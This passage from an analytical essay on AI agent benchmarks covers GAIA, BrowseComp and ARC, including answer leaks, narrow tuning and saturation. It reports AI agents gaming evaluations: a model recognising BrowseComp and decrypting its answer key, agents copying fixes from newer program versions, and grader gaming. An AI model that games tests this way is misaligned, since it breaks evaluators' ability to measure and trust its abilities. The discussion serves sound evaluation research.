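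The paper's main claim is that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from 149 questions taken from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where no suspicious address appeared. However, it found a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most 2 points to the score. The rest of the difference probably reflects which questions fell into each group.

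Commercial agents are harder to check because they show users the final answer and the pages visited, but not the full search. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much to its score.

### Agents that notice they are being tested

An agent that finds an answer key doesn't always use it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the Princeton team used AI to search the logs of agents on several benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which tests time-consuming web tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper online. They did not inspect the GAIA logs this way.

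One task asked for a link to the dog genome files that were most relevant in May 2020. Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched Google and opened a page that contained the exact question, in a dataset that had reused AssistantBench's tasks. It noted that this seemed to be a benchmark task, then looked for genome databases. In another case, GPT-4.1 found an answer in a paper's summary and decided not to use it. Counting every visit to a leaked page as cheating would therefore wrongly flag some agents.

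The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that in 2026 a more capable model, from Anthropic, recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key to get correct answers. Less than a year earlier, Han and colleagues had recommended BrowseComp as a better test for search agents than general exams, but warned that agents might learn to get past simple encryption.

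The leaks had little effect on the score. In a correction to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that improved checks flagged 11 BrowseComp answers that several copies of the model, working together, had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The three lost answers, out of 1,266 questions, lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic marked nine more answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

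These corrections matter more for future tests than for the ranking, because benchmark makers can no longer assume that an agent will treat an unusual question as an ordinary request.

### Answers in the test software

The Princeton team also found a leak in a harness. One of the agents supplied with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had worked examples in its instructions, and some of these were actual test tasks, so the models were given answers without looking for them. The team discovered this only after paying for a full set of runs, and then discarded the results.

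In other cases, the agent uses its tools to find a solution that the test's makers forgot to block. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found such cases in its own logs. On a benchmark of software repairs, some agents looked up newer versions of the program, in which developers had already fixed the fault. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination and distinguish it from grader gaming, in which the agent has no access to the solution but exploits a weakness in the scoring program.

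Successes that depended on solution contamination made up at least 0.1% of the logs on that benchmark and at least 0.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark. Grader gaming accounted for at least 4.8% on one of CAISI's internal tests. The true rates could be higher, because the reviewers could count only what they detected.

Weak test software can make a score meaningless, even if agents don't normally exploit it. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored about 98% on GAIA's public questions without solving them.

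### Estimating how much a leak inflates a score

A tester who has the logs can estimate the effect of a leak by comparing leaked questions with clean ones. If *f* is the share of questions with a leak, *L* the accuracy on those questions and *C* the accuracy on the clean ones, the overall score is *fL* + (1 − *f*)*C*. Had the agent done no better on the leaked questions than on the clean ones, it would have scored *C*. The difference is

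inflation = *f* × (*L* − *C*).

In Leni's audit, the agent answered 124 of the 165 validation questions correctly, or 75.2%. Seven of the 165 runs contained the address of a known GAIA source, and all seven answers were right. The agent answered 117 of the other 158 questions correctly, or 74.1%. The leaked share is 7 ÷ 165, or 4.2%, so leaks inflated the score by an estimated 4.2% × (100% − 74.1%), or 1.1 points.

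The result depends on what the agent would have done without the leak:

| Assumption about the seven flagged questions | Corrected score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| It would have got all seven right | 75.2% | 0 |
| It would have done as well as on the clean questions | 74.1% | 1.1 points |
| It would have got 8 in 11 right, as in Anthropic's new run | 74.0% | 1.2 points |
| It would have got all seven wrong | 70.9% | 4.2 points |

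Leni's makers publish the last figure as a cautious lower limit. It is almost certainly too low as an estimate, because an agent that gets about three-quarters of clean questions right would normally get some of these seven right without help. It would get all seven right about 12% of the time (0.741⁷), so seven correct answers are not strong evidence that it copied. The score's margin of error, 6 or 7 points either way, is larger than any of these corrections.

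The formula also shows why a widespread leak may have little effect. On MedMCQA, Tongyi DeepResearch got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. With 24% of questions leaked, the formula gives an inflation of about 2.5 points. The same leak would inflate the score far more on a hard test. If an agent could answer only 20% of questions without leaks and always copied leaked answers correctly, leaks on 24% of questions would add 19 points.

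The comparison assumes that leaked and clean questions are equally hard, but either group may be harder. Famous questions may be both easy and widely copied. But agents search longer on hard questions, which gives them more chances to come across a leak. In that case, the clean questions are easier, and the formula underestimates the inflation.

Han and colleagues found an example on GPQA. When they compared contaminated questions with clean ones, retrieving a leaked copy did not seem to help Perplexity's deep research agent. But when they reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, its accuracy fell. Rerunning the flagged questions without the leak, several times if the budget allows, is therefore the better method. The formula is useful mainly when rerunning isn't possible.

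### Defences and their limits

Keeping the answers private is the strongest protection against copying, but it prevents outsiders from finding errors in the key and doesn't stop people from solving the questions and sharing their answers. Gating published answers protects them less well because it relies on everyone with access not to repost them. Mialon and colleagues make users promise not to share GAIA's data outside a gated or private page, and NEAR AI has gated its own copy for that reason. But Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were also gated when Han and colleagues tested them, and the leaks came from people who had downloaded the files and reposted them without a gate.

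Many benchmarks include a marker, a unique string of characters that lets AI developers find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if every copy keeps the marker and every developer looks for it. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the marker removed. A marker also doesn't stop an agent from opening a page that hosts the files during a test.

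Testers can block websites known to host answers, but they will miss copies at addresses they don't know, and a broad block can remove pages the agent needs. Blocking the preprint server arXiv, for example, would hide GAIA's paper, which prints sample questions with their answers, but it would also hide sources for some of GAIA's questions. Blocking single pages avoids this problem but takes constant upkeep. Han and colleagues recommend using several imperfect filters in a row, such as a list of blocked sites followed by a search for the exact wording of each question in everything the agent retrieved.

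Wang and colleagues would go further and confine all agents to the same closed collection of documents. This is the safest way to compare models, but it gives up GAIA's aim of testing whether an assistant can cope with the open web.

Encrypting the answer file keeps it out of search results and most training data. Since the Claude Opus 4.6 case, encryption can no longer be relied on to stop a capable agent that has tools and can reach the file.

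Reading the logs catches leaks that the other defences let through. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI explains that it had too many logs for people to read, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples. But such reviewers miss some cases. On one set of medical questions, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the answers that people had judged to be leaked. Anthropic's original checks missed nine cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Outsiders can't read logs that a company doesn't release, so Han and colleagues ask developers to publish them, or at least a summary, along with the filters they used.

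Hamin and Edelman add that testers should state in the task what the agent may and may not do. An agent told only to answer a question, and given free access to the web, breaks no instruction by reading a page that contains the answer. A clear rule makes violations easier to identify, though it doesn't prevent them.

Once answers have leaked and models have memorised them, the only defence is new questions. GAIA's makers suggested changing the questions every year, but the public set was still the 2023 one when Leni's makers used it in 2026. The benchmark *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) generates its questions automatically from recent information. Its makers plan to update it once a year by giving the best models every question without web access, deleting those that most of the models answer correctly, and generating replacements from newer facts. They consider more frequent updates impractical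 because suitable new facts are scarce and producing the questions is expensive.

Many new models can come out in a year, and basing questions on recent facts doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers through search. *LiveBrowseComp* archives old versions of its questions so that others can repeat the tests, and distributes the benchmark through Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues found most of their leaks. Its questions may be too new for a model to remember, but an agent could still find them if someone posted an open copy with the answers.

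## When systems are tuned to the test

A score can also rise without any answers leaking. Developers can train a model on thousands of invented questions like the benchmark's, design the harness around the kinds of questions in the benchmark, keep whichever version scores best, or run several models on each question. Any of these methods may make a system more generally useful, but they become narrow tuning when they raise the score on one benchmark more than they improve the ability it is meant to measure.

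The maintainers of the GAIA leaderboard ask developers not to train on the public questions. Nothing stops developers from training on imitations.

### Inventing practice questions

GAIA's 466 questions are too few to train a model on, even if the rules allowed it. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, describe how a team at Alibaba generated its own. Their building block is a set of things that share a relation, which they call a knowledge projection. For a relation *R* and a set *V*,

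*R*(*V*) = everything that stands in relation *R* to some member of *V*.

If *R* is "born in" and *V* is the 1990s, *R*(*V*) is everyone born in the 1990s. A question asks for the members that several such sets share, and any of the sets can depend on the answer to another question. One example asks which of a team's 2004–05 players were born in the 1990s, and describes the team only as an East German football club founded in 1966. A solver must identify the club, Berliner FC Dynamo, before looking at its players.

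The team made its training material in five steps:

1. A program followed links at random through a saved copy of Wikipedia, and a language model wrote questions from the articles along the way.
2. An agent tried each question five times. The team kept the 18,000 or so that it answered correctly at least once.
3. A second agent made the questions harder by replacing a stated fact with a smaller question whose answer is that fact. It rejected smaller questions that a model could answer without searching.
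4. An agent solved the harder questions, and the team kept 5,000 records of attempts that reached the right answer.
5. The model in training learned to imitate those records, then practised further with rewards for correct answers.

The result is a large supply of questions that, like most of GAIA's, require a chain of lookups and have a short answer, but they lack GAIA's human checking. Even in the football example, the formula covers births from 1900 to 1999, while the question says the 90s. A player born in the 1990s would have been 15 at most that season.

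The training worked. The table compares two agents running on the same open model, QwQ-32B. Search-o1 is a harness that lets the model search the web, and WebWalkerQA is a separate benchmark of questions whose answers lie several links deep in websites.

| | GAIA (subset) | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| WebShaper | 53.3% | 49.7% |
| Gain | 13.5 points | 15.6 points |

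The gain was at least as large on the other benchmark, so the model hadn't merely adapted to GAIA. But the harness changed along with the training, and the answers on both benchmarks are short facts found by browsing. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a subset of 103 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly 10 points. A language model marked the answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those on GAIA's own leaderboard. The whole gain on GAIA came from Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3, each agent apparently solved two of the 12 questions.

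Training on invented questions doesn't always help. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that earlier synthetic datasets typically lowered models' scores on tests of tool use. Tao and colleagues compared four training sets of 5,000 examples each, and QwQ-32B scored between 41.7% and 53.3% on GAIA depending on the set. With the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, WebShaper beat the next best set by only one question.

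By late 2026, some developers were reusing the structure of existing questions to create new tasks. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes taking queries from open datasets and the web, breaking each into the given facts, the constraints and the desired output, and building new tasks with the same structure. The developers also check the new tasks for leaked answers and for similarity to existing ones. These checks can remove near-copies, but they leave the structure in place. A company can therefore truthfully say that it never trained on a benchmark's questions, even if its model was trained on thousands of questions with the same structure.

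### A harness built for GAIA

*JoyAgent-JDGenie* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually open account of engineering for GAIA. The team, mostly from the Chinese retailer JD.com, wrote 17 tools for reading PDFs, spreadsheets, audio, video and other files. One agent decides each step as it goes, while a small group of agents works from a plan. A critic model then compares the two attempts and writes the final answer in GAIA's required format.

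The team tried several versions of each main component on the 165 public questions:

| Component | Scores on the public questions |
|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4.1 55.8%, o4-mini 66.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 68.3%, Claude 4 Sonnet 75.2% |
| Search engine | Bing 58.8%, three engines combined 68.5%, DuckDuckGo 70.9%, Google 75.2% |
| Agents | Teams with a browser agent 52.7% and 58.8%, team without one 70.3%, single agent 71.5%, single agent and team with critic 75.2% |

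Changing the search engine moved the score by up to 16 points. The developers think Google did best because the service they used could filter results by date and place, which they call essential for GAIA. GAIA's questions often specify a date, so this choice of search engine may help less with the undated questions people usually ask.

The browser agent is a clearer case of narrow tuning. It could operate web pages, but the developers left it out because teams that included it scored at least 11 points lower than the team without it. Its absence doesn't lower the score on GAIA, where no question requires more than clicking on a website, but an assistant that has to fill in a booking form would need it.

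The critic's benefit is easier to defend, because users also gain when a second model catches a mistake. The critic added 3.7 points, or six questions, over the best single agent. In three complete runs, the system found the right answer at least once on 82.4% of questions. A perfect way of choosing among the runs would therefore have added 12 questions to the 124 it got right in a single run.

The developers compared all these versions on the same 165 public questions and kept the best in each row. Some will have won partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new questions. On GAIA's hidden set, the finished system scored 67.1%, eight points below its public score. A different mix of difficulty levels can't explain the drop, because the system would have scored about 75% on the hidden set if it had matched its public results at each level. Chance could just about explain it, since the margin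 of error on the difference is 8.5 points.

### From 15% to 93%

The table tracks the leading GAIA scores. Some developers reported results on the public questions and others on the hidden ones, so not all rows are directly comparable.

| Date | System | Score | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | 15% | All | GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | Trase | 35.6% | Hidden | Not listed |
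| February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 67.4% | Public | o3 |
| 2025 | h2oGPTe | 75%, later 79.7% | Hidden | Not listed |
| By April 2026 | Alibaba's OPS-Agentic-Search | 92.4% | Hidden | Six model families |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai | 93.4% | Hidden | Several |

In 2023, Mialon and colleagues chose GPT-4's plugins by hand. Ten months later, Trase's agent led the leaderboard with 35.55%, according to Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*. Both models and harnesses had improved by then, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from each. Progress on the hidden set then slowed, and *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) still put the top score there at around 35%.

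OpenAI's Deep Research, which ran on the company's reasoning model o3, nearly doubled that, though on the public questions. Steel.dev lists 67.36% for one attempt per question and 72.57% when the system made 64 attempts and gave the most consistent answer. The new base model contributed to the gain but doesn't explain all of it. When Princeton's researchers later ran o3 in a general-purpose harness, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, it scored 32.7% on the public questions, according to *GAIA Benchmark*. OpenAI's tools and its preparation of the model for browsing probably account for much of the difference.

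Engineering accounted for a good part of the next rise in scores. Trase reviewed earlier tests and fixed network errors that had led to wrong answers. Its score on the hidden set reached 66.78%. *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test* reported 75% on that set, and *H2O.ai Breaks New World Record for Most Accurate Agentic AI* later reported 79.7%.

The systems that passed 90% combine models from several companies. Alibaba's entry used Qwen, Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi. NVIDIA's entry, which scored 90.37%, uses a small model to send each task to suitable tools or larger models. Engineering still mattered. Steel.dev lists two versions of Lenovo's Lemon Agent that use the same three models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and o3. The earlier version scored 88.37% and the later one 91.36%, a gain of nine questions.

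GAIA's leaderboard also raises the top scores by showing only the best run. Some systems appear in several versions, and two from Microsoft differ in score by a single question. Gaps of a point or two near the top therefore mean little.

#### The June 2026 entry

*CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) describes how the company's system correctly answered 281 of GAIA's 301 hidden questions (the other 165 of the 466 are now public). The engineers didn't train a model, but spent five months and about $30,000 on the harness, including $7,000 to run the models. The harness checks every action and intermediate result, and tries up to seven ways of fetching a web page before giving up. The company also guarded against leaks by blocking GAIA's datasets and requiring the system to use live tools before submitting an answer, but these precautions don't prevent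 engineers from tuning the harness to the test.

The leaderboard and the company give different accounts of which models the system used. The leaderboard lists NVIDIA's small routing model, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a mathematics model from the Qwen family. The company mentions Claude for reasoning, Gemini for images and OpenAI's models where useful. The Level 3 score is 87.76% on the leaderboard and 89.80% according to the company. Only the company's figure fits the total of 281.

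Two of the named models scored far lower in Hugging Face's harness. Kapoor and colleagues recorded 62.8% for GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 28.5%. The older Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in the same harness, so Opus 4.1's low score probably reflects a poor match between model and harness. These runs used the public questions, 27 of which the July 2026 audit found defective, while the June entry answered the hidden ones. The 31-point gap between GPT-5 and the June entry is therefore only a rough indication of how much the engineering and the other models added.

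### Practising for ARC

The 2025 ARC competition weakened the designers' expectation that their puzzles would resist preparation. They had expected this because every puzzle has its own rule and the official test puzzles are private. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 16.53% for the runner-up. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the team extended the 2024 winner's test-time training and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. NVARC had no access to the private puzzles, but it practised on so many similar ones that the private ones were more familiar.

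Commercial models may have had similar practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". Those are the colours that ARC's public materials use for 3 and 6, so the foundation concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

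ARC Prize (2025) calls the broader problem "knowledge-dependent overfitting". In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a private test exposes it. Here the model succeeds on the private test because the private puzzles closely resemble public ones that it trained on. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether companies did this on purpose, or how much it raised their scores. The colour names show that a model knew ARC's conventions, but they don't settle either question, because it could know those conventions without having seen a private puzzle or solved one by recalling a similar one.

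Very small networks provide better evidence that practice can produce a narrow skill. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, but it is far too small to be a general assistant. A system can therefore score high on ARC-AGI-1 and do little else, although this doesn't mean that large models got their scores the same way.

One reply is that people learn a skill by training on that kind of task. A student who works through old exams and then passes a new one has learned something. The foundation partly agrees. It describes the recent gains as real progress and says that reasoning models can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from what they know.

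The reply is convincing for an assistant, because people who need a spreadsheet read correctly don't care how many spreadsheets the model practised on. It is weaker for ARC, because by Chollet's formula a solver that needed a huge number of practice puzzles should get less credit than a person who needed none. ARC scores don't account for that practice, and companies rarely disclose how much of it their models had.

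### Checks for narrow tuning

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, then test the system on both sets. *LiveBrowseComp* did this for BrowseComp and found that models' scores fell by 14 to 36 points. GAIA's hidden set allows a weaker check. Its questions are as old as the public ones, but developers can't use them to compare harnesses question by question. JoyAgent's score was eight points lower on the hidden set than on the public one. Trase's fell less, from 70.3% to 66.8%, although the two results may come from different versions of its agent.

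Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones, since the answers stay the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five paraphrases of each public GAIA question and tested 15 models in a single harness. According to Princeton's page *Benchmark: GAIA*, the most accurate agent scored 79.2% on the original wording but kept only 0.88 of that score on the paraphrases, or about 70%. Another agent fell from 73.3% to about 70%, which erased the first one's lead. The declines may be due to sensitivity to wording or to faulty paraphrases. GAIA's questions depend on details such as the date of a source or the number of decimal places, and a paraphrase that omits one of them changes the answer.

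Altering the task itself is a stricter test. In *Agent Behavior as Code*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, scored 76.4% on GAIA's public questions and 59.5% on the 378 altered versions described earlier.

The 17-point drop may be less damaging than it looks, because the researchers themselves call the variants' AI-written reference answers unreliable. Suppose Claude was just as good at the variants but was marked wrong whenever the reference answer was wrong. If 22% of the reference answers were wrong, that would explain the whole drop (0.764 × 0.78 ≈ 0.595). If 10% were wrong, Claude would have scored about 69%, leaving about nine points of the drop unexplained. People would have to check the reference answers to find out which figure is closer.

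The same study found evidence that GAIA is hard to solve with fixed recipes. The researchers' own agent writes a program for each task and saves it. A program saved from an original GAIA question, rerun with new values, solved about 27% of that question's unseen variants. Programs saved from school mathematics problems solved about 96% of variants, which differed only in names and numbers. Faulty reference answers also lower the GAIA figure, but not by enough to explain the difference. Tuning a system for GAIA therefore has to improve broader skills, such as searching and reading files, so it is more likely to be useful elsewhere.

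Testing the system on a similar benchmark that its developers didn't tune it for shows whether those skills carry over. WebShaper passes this check, gaining 15.6 points on WebWalkerQA. A less similar test, such as operating a computer, would be more informative. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* and CustomGPT.ai's announcement report results only on GAIA.

Repeated runs reveal how much of a score was luck. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated the average of

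(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a task. A task contributes 1 if all five runs end the same way, and 0.36 if one run differs from the other four. The most accurate agent scored 0.84. An agent would get that figure if one run differed on a quarter of the tasks and all five agreed on the rest.

Accuracy on GAIA rose a great deal over about two years of model releases, but the researchers' broader measure of reliability barely improved. In the *Agent Behavior as Code* tests, changing the order of related tasks changed the outcome on 19.4% of the altered Level 1 questions. Repeating a test can show that a system's best score was lucky, but it can't detect tuning, because a narrowly tuned system may give the same results every time.

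Cost helps show whether a higher score comes from a better system or from more spending. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq put the same model in a harness that repeatedly tests and revises its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per puzzle. The cost per solved puzzle rose from about $2.60 to $57. NVARC's system solved fewer puzzles, but at about $0.83 per solved puzzle. It was the cheapest of the three and also the most specialised, so a low cost doesn't prove that a system is general. But if a score rises while the cost stays steady, developers can't simply have paid for more attempts.

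### Applying the checks to GAIA

Most of GAIA's rise since 2023 doesn't depend on harnesses built for the benchmark. The best agent in Rabanser and colleagues' tests scored 79.2% using a simple loop with a browser, a code tool and a file reader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.4% in software made mainly for programmers. If 79.2% is what a good model can do with ordinary tools, about 64 of the 78 points between GPT-4's score and the June 2026 record came without GAIA-specific engineering. Even the 70% that remains after rewording is 55 points above GPT-4's score.

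That estimate could be too high, because the public questions have been online since 2023 and models may have learned some of the answers. Models may also have practised GAIA-like questions during training, as the Alibaba and Sage methods show, and using a general-purpose harness does not remove that advantage. The estimate could also be too low, because the defective public questions may keep even an excellent agent near 83.6%.

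The last 14 points are harder to interpret because the published results don't separate the effects of better tools, extra checking, several models, repeated submissions and a different set of questions, all of which could have contributed. Some of these would also help an ordinary user, such as having seven ways to fetch a web page, but leaving units out of answers helps mainly on GAIA.

The 93.36% score is good evidence that a small team can now combine commercial models into a system that answers nearly all of GAIA's hidden questions. It isn't a score for any single model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, and a buyer can't assume the system will get 93% of a company's own research questions right. CustomGPT.ai could test this by running the unchanged June version several times on questions its engineers have never seen, then publishing the average score and the cost.

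## What to do once models match people

A benchmark like GAIA compares AI systems with people and with one another, and it can stop being useful for one purpose before the other. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computer tasks, still distinguished between agents after one first passed its human score in December 2025. Before retiring a benchmark, its makers should therefore say which purpose it no longer serves.

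### Deciding that a benchmark is finished

Testers can decide in advance how far below people a system may score and still count as equal, then require the system's whole margin of error to lie above that line. This keeps them from ending the comparison too soon, which can happen if they only require the best score to lie within sampling error of the human baseline. A small benchmark has a wide margin of error, so on 30 questions, a system that scored 70% would be statistically hard to tell from people who scored 80%.

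The top system on GAIA answered 281 of the 301 hidden questions correctly, or about 93%, compared with 92% for people. The lower end of its margin of error is about 90.5%, so it would count as equal to people if the testers had allowed a shortfall of two points. It would have needed about 285 correct answers to show that it was better than 92%.

For ranking systems, the number of tasks still left to win matters more. When two systems attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails can separate them. If there are *n* such tasks and the systems are equally good, the chance that one of them wins all *n* is

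2 × 0.5ⁿ.

That is 6% for five tasks and 3% for six. Once the leading model fails fewer than six tasks, a single run can't establish by the usual 5% standard that a new model is better, even if the new model solves every task.

| Benchmark | Leading score | Left to win |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hidden questions | 93.4% (June 2026) | At most 20 questions |
| OSWorld-Verified | 90.2% (July 2026) | About 36 tasks |
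| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% (November 2026) | About 5 puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 100% (December 2026) | None |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | 81.2% (December 2026) | The equivalent of about 10 games |

By this count, ARC-AGI-2 can no longer rank the best systems, while ARC-AGI-3 still can in its minimal harness.

Wrong answer keys reduce the number further. If 5% of GAIA's hidden questions were defective and the top system missed all of those, it would have only about five sound questions left to get right. The July 2026 audit found more than three times that rate of defects in the public set. On that set, the best agent in Princeton's reliability tests averaged 79.2%, about seven questions short of the 83.6% it would score by getting only the sound questions right. A developer who keeps working on the last few questions may only be learning to reproduce the answer key's mistakes.

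Leaks and narrow tuning can also bring a score close to the ceiling, so the remaining check is to test models on new questions. About 100 would usually be enough to reveal a drop of ten points from GAIA's top score. At GAIA's original rate of two hours per question, writing and checking them would take about 200 hours. People would have to answer them too, since a lower score for models might only mean the new questions were harder.

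GAIA still lacks a test that uses new questions of the same kind. The closest attempts reworded or altered its existing questions, and no person checked the answers to the altered questions. It is reasonable to stop using GAIA to rank the leading systems, but it is less certain that those systems would match people on new questions.

### New questions of the same kind

Mialon and colleagues proposed refreshing GAIA every year, but that doesn't seem to have happened. In mid-2026 the public set still had the same questions as in 2023, including the defective ones.

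Replacing all 466 questions would cost about $28,000 at $30 an hour, roughly what CustomGPT.ai spent on preparing its system for the test, so cost is not an obvious obstacle. The bigger problem is that a refresh removes leaked answers and dead web pages but doesn't make the questions harder. If today's systems can really answer questions like these, they will score in the 90s again.

A refresh also makes old and new scores hard to compare. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports a case from October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered in fourth place on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis uses to rank AI models. It lost that place about a week later, when Artificial Analysis updated the index.

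Benchmark makers can limit score inflation by replacing a third of the questions each year and reporting scores on the old and new questions separately. If people do equally well on both but a system does much worse on the new ones, its earlier score was probably inflated.

### The same questions with a different measure

Benchmark makers can also keep the questions and measure something other than accuracy. Princeton's reliability page, *Benchmark: GAIA*, rates 15 agents on consistency, how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right, and how well they handle faults and changes of wording. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, ranks third for overall reliability, although the top three reliability scores are only 0.01 apart.

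The confidence scores separate the agents more clearly. One score measures how likely an agent was to express more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scored 0.57, and the agent ranked first for reliability scored 0.80. Someone using the most accurate agent would get more correct answers but little help in spotting the wrong ones. GAIA could remain useful for measuring how well agents' confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, long after its accuracy scores have stopped separating systems.

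But a reliability score can't replace accuracy, because an agent that fails a question every time is perfectly consistent on that question. The weakest agent answered only 12.9% of questions correctly, yet its outcomes were as consistent from run to run as the most accurate agent's, with both scoring 0.84.

This kind of reliability is hard to compare with people's. Testers can erase an agent's memory between runs, but a person who answers the same question five times will remember the first attempt. Testers would instead have to give people five similar questions and show that all five were equally hard.

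Cost and time are easier to compare, since GAIA reports how long people took. But a company can lower its prices without improving its model.

### A new kind of task

The ARC Prize Foundation usually responds to high scores by building a new test. In a March 2026 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2026), the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop described yearly releases up to a fifth version, each aimed at the largest remaining gap between people and AI.

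Knoop argued that the tests predict which abilities will soon be useful. He said that AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until reasoning models arrived, and that the models from November and December 2025 that beat ARC-AGI-2 were also good at writing software as agents. He expected progress on ARC-AGI-3 to show when agents could work in unfamiliar settings.

The first case fits well, but the second fits only loosely. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved only about half of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles even with Poetiq's harness, so coding agents were already useful well before that test was saturated. Two cases are also too few to show that a benchmark can forecast anything.

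The tests are also becoming obsolete faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, but a model passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after 16 months, and models beat ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months with the Provider Adapter. A test that takes a year to build may soon be useful for less than a year, though ARC-AGI-3 is still useful when models are run with the Standard harness.

### Giving up human ease

The last choice is to use tasks that most people can't do, as BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam do. The makers then need another way to show that each task is fair. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that hardly anyone could have found. For a research question with a short factual answer, the makers need several experts to reach the answer independently, which costs much more than GAIA's two checkers.

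### ARC-AGI-4 and the problem of testing invention

ARC-AGI-4 may have to combine these last two choices. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, and that it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. In September 2026, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Case and Danger outline how their puzzle-solving program might be extended to ARC-AGI-4, but note that no official release material existed when they wrote.

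The ARC Prize Foundation has not said whether ordinary people must be able to solve every task in ARC-AGI-4. The November 2026 version of its *ARC-AGI Series* still puts "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" at the core of the design, but the foundation has not given a specific rule like ARC-AGI-3's, which required at least two testers to finish each game.

The foundation's main reason for the principle is that the human mind is the only proof that general intelligence can exist, so it is the natural reference point. The foundation also relies on Chollet's argument that built-in knowledge and training data can produce skill without generality. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, added that looking for problems that people can solve and AI can't gives researchers specific failures to work on.

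Invention is hard to fit into this principle. Margaret Boden, who studied creativity, distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. Ordinary people have the first kind all the time, as when they wedge a door open with a shoe. A game could test for the first kind by requiring a player to combine objects in a way that nothing on the screen suggests, and the foundation could keep its rule that two people must finish. Ideas new in history are rare, so if ARC-AGI-4 requires them, nearly all of its human testers will fail as well.

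The foundation's statements don't make clear which kind it means. *ARC-AGI Series* says that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery", which sounds like the historical kind. But most people never make a scientific discovery, so this compares AI with the best of humanity, whereas the earlier tests compared it with members of the public.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with a result from November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. According to Faisal, the foundation cites this proof as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. People may still be better at deciding which problems are worth stating, but this narrower claim is difficult to test because it may take years to learn whether a new question was a good one.

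The ARC Prize Foundation's 2025 definition of AGI is based on there being no tasks left that are easy for humans but hard for AI (ARC Prize, 2025). If the foundation stopped requiring tasks to be easy for humans because it had run out of such tasks, AGI would already have arrived by that definition. The foundation's September 2026 wording avoids this problem by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which includes skills that only a few people ever master.

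### What people still do better

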